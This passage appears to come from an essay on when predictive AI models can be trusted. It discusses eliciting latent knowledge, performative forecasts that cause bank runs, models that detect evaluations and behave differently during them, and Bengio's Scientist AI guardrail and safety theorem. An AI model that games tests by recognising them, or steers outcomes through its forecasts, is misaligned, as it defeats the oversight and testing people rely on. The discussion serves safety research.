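Some of this disagreement would disappear if everyone used "trust" the same way, though the choice of definition doesn't affect how often a model is right. Koskinen uses the word for an attitude that only makes sense towards someone who can betray us. She contrasts this with thinner notions, such as Philip Nickel's, on which trusting a machine means believing that it is worth relying on and that we are entitled to rely on it. C. Thi Nguyen says a climber can trust a rope, meaning the climber has stopped questioning whether it will hold. A survey co-written by Durán describes debates over the "extra factor" that is supposed to turn reliance into trust.

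| Question | Kind of question | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model accurate on cases like this one? | fact | tests on such cases |
| Can testers predict where an opaque model will fail? | fact | comparing their predictions with later failures |
| Would a simpler model do as well? | fact | testing both |
| Can anyone trust a model, or only rely on it? | word | agreeing on a definition |
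| Does a network need a new category of justification? | mostly word | saying how finely to divide the categories |
| Must somebody understand an instrument before scientists rely on it? | standard | weighing the errors this would prevent against the results it would cost |

Koskinen and Ortmann could agree on definitions and accept that AlphaFold2 is accurate, that nobody fully understands it and that no one can blame it for a mistake. They could still disagree about whether science should require someone to answer for the model itself or only for the tests. Requiring someone to answer for the model would have kept biologists from relying on many useful protein structures. Requiring it only for the tests gives the testers more responsibility, because they would have to state which cases their evidence covers and withdraw their approval when the cases change.

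## Predictors whose answers people act on

A predictor can mislead its users even when tests have shown that it is accurate on exactly the kind of case they care about. It may be accurate about what people will report rather than about what is true. Its answers may change the events they describe. Or it may be accurate only when it can detect a test. People who use a well-understood theory are better protected, because they can see what its terms refer to and what its predictions depend on.

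### Predicting what a camera will show

In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a vault that contains a diamond, with a camera pointed at it. A predictor trained on the camera's images learns to forecast later ones. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the forecast "the camera will show a diamond" is correct even though the diamond is gone. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) retell the example in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

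The mistake gets worse if the owner uses the forecasts to choose a security plan. Suppose that when guards are on duty, thieves succeed 5% of the time and are too rushed to set up a screen, so the camera shows the diamond 95% of the time. Without guards, thieves succeed 20% of the time and always set up a screen, so the camera always shows a diamond. The predictor gives both figures correctly, and an owner who picks the plan with the better forecast will dismiss the guards.

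Someone with a theory of how light travels from the diamond to the camera can ask about the diamond and the image separately. The predictor may also contain information about the diamond, since this would help it forecast the images. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The obvious approach of training the predictor to answer "Is the diamond there?", using answers from people who have watched the footage, may not work. If those people don't notice the screens, a network that reports what they would conclude gets the same score as one that reports the truth.

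Hubinger and colleagues apply the example to language models. Here the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet, and the model learns to predict what that process will collect. If 70% of the web pages that answer a question repeat a myth, a model that gives the myth a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated about web pages. Developers usually train such a model further on people's ratings of its answers, but those ratings depend on what people believe and like.

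Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with a model that only predicts observations. One suggestion was to have it predict what a researcher would write a year after starting a project. Users would then need to be sure that the model was predicting a trustworthy author. A prompt that mentions the New York Times does not guarantee this, because anyone can write those words. The model might even predict the output of another AI system.

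### Forecasts that change the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction that affects what happens. For example, a traffic forecast can send drivers onto another road. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether public forecasts of social events can be accurate at all, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate forecast exists if the outcome changes smoothly with what the forecaster announces. For a yes-or-no event, the true probability cannot be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%, so the two must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%.

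They may be equal at more than one point. Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the risk that a bank will suffer a run. If the announced risk is low, most depositors stay calm and the true risk is 5%. If it is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 97%. Both "5%" and "97%" are therefore accurate once announced. A common way to score forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a run and 0 for no run:

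expected error of "5%" = 0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0475
expected error of "97%" = 0.97 × (0.97 − 1)² + 0.03 × (0.97 − 0)² = 0.0291

A predictor rewarded for accuracy therefore does better by causing the run. An accurate forecast p has an expected error of p × (1 − p), so the accurate forecast that makes the outcome more certain gets the better score. Over 1,000 such banks, a predictor that always announced 97% would be perfectly calibrated and have a better record than one that always announced 5%, but it would cause about 920 more runs.

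An economist's forecast could start a bank run too. But a good theory of bank runs would describe how depositors respond to each announcement, so its users could see both possible outcomes and announce the low figure.

A predictor trying to get the best score may not even give an accurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank in which announcing a risk p has this effect:

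true risk = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The announcements 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. But announcing 100% makes the true risk 94.6% and gives an expected squared error of 0.054, lower than the 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90%. The best-scoring forecast therefore causes the run and exaggerates the risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scores that bring the best forecast as close as they like to an accurate one. They show that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proposes scores that rely on audits to discourage manipulation.

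Most predictors learn from past records, which their answers could not have affected, so training does not directly reward influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several other ways the problem could arise. A model might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or competition might favour predictors that happen to influence events. For example, a newspaper that tries two predictors for a year and keeps the one with the lower error may keep the one that caused the runs, even though nobody designed either to cause them.

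Private forecasts can have similar effects. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 100 patients will die, so the doctors withdraw treatment and all 100 die. All 100 predictions will count as correct, even if 30 of the patients would have lived with treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that such feedback loops can entrench bias against marginalised groups. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), these effects are more common than people may think, and they are a distribution shift that the predictor causes. A test on old cases cannot reveal that shift, because the predictor was not in use when those cases occurred.

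### Asking a different question

Sometimes no single forecast is accurate. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever the announced risk of a run is above 20%, which reduces the true risk to 2%. Otherwise the true risk is 40%. If the predictor announces 40%, the true risk is 2%, and if it announces 2%, the true risk is 40%. (The 1954 result does not apply, because the true risk jumps when the announcement passes 20%.)

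The regulator would learn more from two forecasts, one for stepping in and one for staying out. *Joint Scoring Rules* presents such conditional forecasts as a way around the problem, because they take the user's response into account. But the regulator can take only one action, so only the forecast for that action can be checked against what happens. Depositors and investors may also respond in ways the question didn't specify.

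Another suggestion is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that somebody will read it, so the answer would describe a situation that won't occur. Heitzig mainly worries that a capable system could learn to choose among several accurate answers to bring about outcomes it favours. The proposed solution is to report a range, fixed by a rule that leaves the system no choice.

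In simple cases, the rule starts with the risk if the predictor gives no answer. The predictor works out what the risk would be if it announced that figure, then repeats this with each new figure until the figure stops changing. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, a starting risk of 30% gives 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and so on down to 10%, so the predictor reports "10% to 30%". A starting risk of 70% leads to "70% to 90%".

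This works if people always react to an announced range as they would to some single figure in it. The predictor also has to know how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig acknowledges that estimating these reactions is an open problem.

### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Any system that can detect a test can behave differently during it, whether or not anybody designed it to, and its test results are then weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

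There is growing evidence that current AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite several studies of this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said it was now scientifically clear that such models are likely to know when somebody is testing them. He was talking about general-purpose models, and this evidence does not show that a specialised program such as AlphaFold behaves differently in tests.

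If a system never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails as often as it does in use, then:

failure rate in tests = failure rate in use × share of tests it does not recognise

Suppose the system fails in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and passes all of those. It will fail only 0.1% of tests overall, and has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it recognises every test, we can't learn how it behaves in use from its test results, however many tests it passes.

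This differs from an ordinary shift between test cases and real ones, which testers can reduce by making the tests more realistic. A more capable system may detect smaller differences between a test and real use, so a test realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. The risk is smaller where people eventually check every answer, as in weather forecasting, because a model gains little by behaving well only on certain days. The risk is greatest for oracle use, because nobody checks most of the answers.

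Law-like behaviour in nature does not present this difficulty. Halley's comet follows the same orbit whether or not an astronomer is watching.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a predictor with no stake in what happens. LawZero calls this system the Scientist AI and models it on the laws of physics. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that gravity pulls an apple down the same way regardless of the moral character of the person sleeping under the tree.

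The designers begin by changing the training data. The data would record that a certain website claimed on a certain date that the Earth is flat, rather than presenting "the Earth is flat" as a fact. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would appear as facts, and even statements in scientific papers would normally appear as claims. The system would then have to consider "the Earth is flat" as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote it, and estimate the probability that it is true.

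The source matters because a careful author is more likely to publish a claim if it is true. If a website would publish the claim just as readily if it were false, finding it there is not evidence that it is true, however often the website repeats it. Users could ask the system for the probability that the claim is true, and not only for what somebody would write about it.

This may not be enough to find out what happened to the diamond. Inside the network, "the diamond is in the vault" might come to mean "the camera shows a diamond". Bengio and colleagues expect other data to prevent this, because the same words must also help explain many other records, which a wrong meaning would fit badly. That is plausible if the vault has a scale as well as a camera, but less so if the thief has fooled every instrument. They acknowledge they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge,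 since a network might hold information it cannot express in sentences. When an audience member asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of such statements could drift (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*).

The designers also want to keep the consequences of the system's answers out of its training. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data. They could not reward it or choose between versions based on what happened after people used its answers. They could add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records.

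In the bank example, the system would estimate how likely a run would be if it announced each possible figure, such as 5% or 97%. A separate program would then choose what to announce, following written rules that outsiders could inspect. If the rule were to prefer the accurate forecast with the lowest risk of harm, the program would announce 5%. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that making these estimates accurate is an open problem. The rules also cover only what the developers do. If customers buy whichever company's predictor has the best record, the market could still favour predictors that cause the events they forecast.

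Finally, the designers separate the part that has ideas from the part that judges them. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator gives each a probability. The generator may be biased or misleading as long as the estimator is not, much as a proof checker can work with an untrustworthy prover. The estimator can also serve as a guardrail, which withholds an answer if giving it would raise the risk of some specified harm too much. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds:

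log-odds = ln(probability ÷ (1 − probability))

If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of about 0.7. A guardrail that limits this increase to 0.5 would withhold the answer.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator. People first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. An estimator counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The limit is:

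chance of a dangerous estimator ≤ C × R

To define R, take networks with random starting weights and group them by how far their answers are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. The proof is short:

1. In every group, the share of dangerous networks at the start is at most R.
2. Training multiplies this share by at most C, so it never exceeds C × R in any group.
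3. The overall chance is a weighted average over the groups, so it cannot exceed C × R either.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the evidence that both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be calculated directly in practice.

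Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But one fault can cause many errors. If 1% of networks treated every message in a soothing tone as safe, and all the harmful messages had that tone, the share would be 1%. They accept that dangerous networks could be much more common if harmful errors match patterns that are common among networks.

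They expect C to be small because training never rewards a network for causing harm. This removes one important source of danger, but training can also produce behavior that nobody intended to reward. The COVID-19 networks learned to use markers on the X-rays because doing so reduced their errors. The argument therefore works only if whatever makes an estimator dangerous does little to help it predict the training data. Investigators could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but finding none would not prove it.

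Even if both numbers are small, the theorem leaves out several sources of harm:

- Honest errors. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give with the same data. If the data do not reveal a hazard, the ideal reasoner can miss it too.
- Faulty source attribution. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for turning raw text into attributed claims, but do not provide a method that meets them.
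- Misuse and manipulation. The theorem does not cover people who use an honest system to do harm, or who choose the training data to mislead it.
- Larger systems. It covers a single estimator, and not several that interact or an agent built on top of one.

Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the ideal reasoner's answers would be safe taken together. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1. If 100 answers each raise them by 0.05, the guardrail allows every one, but together they raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 148.

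Nobody has tested the whole design at the scale of the leading models. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, but a full-scale version would cost billions. Critics cited in the summary doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, or ready in time, but their objections there don't refute the theorem.

### Indifferent but wrong

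Bengio argues that a very good simulator of the laws of physics would be trustworthy because it would have no preferences. But people would also trust it because it was accurate. Newton's law of gravity has no preferences either, and it led Le Verrier to predict a planet that did not exist. Nature's own laws are never wrong, but people have only theories about them, and must check separately how accurate those theories are.

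Wiblin compares the Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no goals for the weather. But one of the weather models described earlier, trained without data on strong cyclones, could not forecast a category 5 storm. An estimator with no goals could fail in the same way if its training data contained nothing similar to the case it was estimating.

Indifference is also harder to establish for a network than for a formula. Newton's formula visibly contains only masses, a distance and a constant, so it cannot favour one outcome because somebody would benefit. Nobody can confirm the same of a large network by reading its weights, so the case for the Scientist AI's indifference depends on how its developers trained it. Outsiders could check part of that, such as whether the data were fixed and whether the developers used later events to choose between versions.

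A guarantee of indifference helps less when the predictor makes more honest errors. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a predictor slants its answers, in which case half of them would be wrong. If it does not slant them, honest errors make 20% of them wrong. The user should expect 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%, of the answers to be wrong. Proof of indifference would reduce this only to 20%. If the honest error rate were 1%, the same proof would reduce the expected share from 5.9% to 1%.

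Slanted errors may do more damage than unslanted ones because they can all push people toward the same harmful decision, so even a small reduction in them could be valuable. But a user whose predictor makes unslanted errors 20% of the time mainly needs better data, or some way to tell which answers are wrong.
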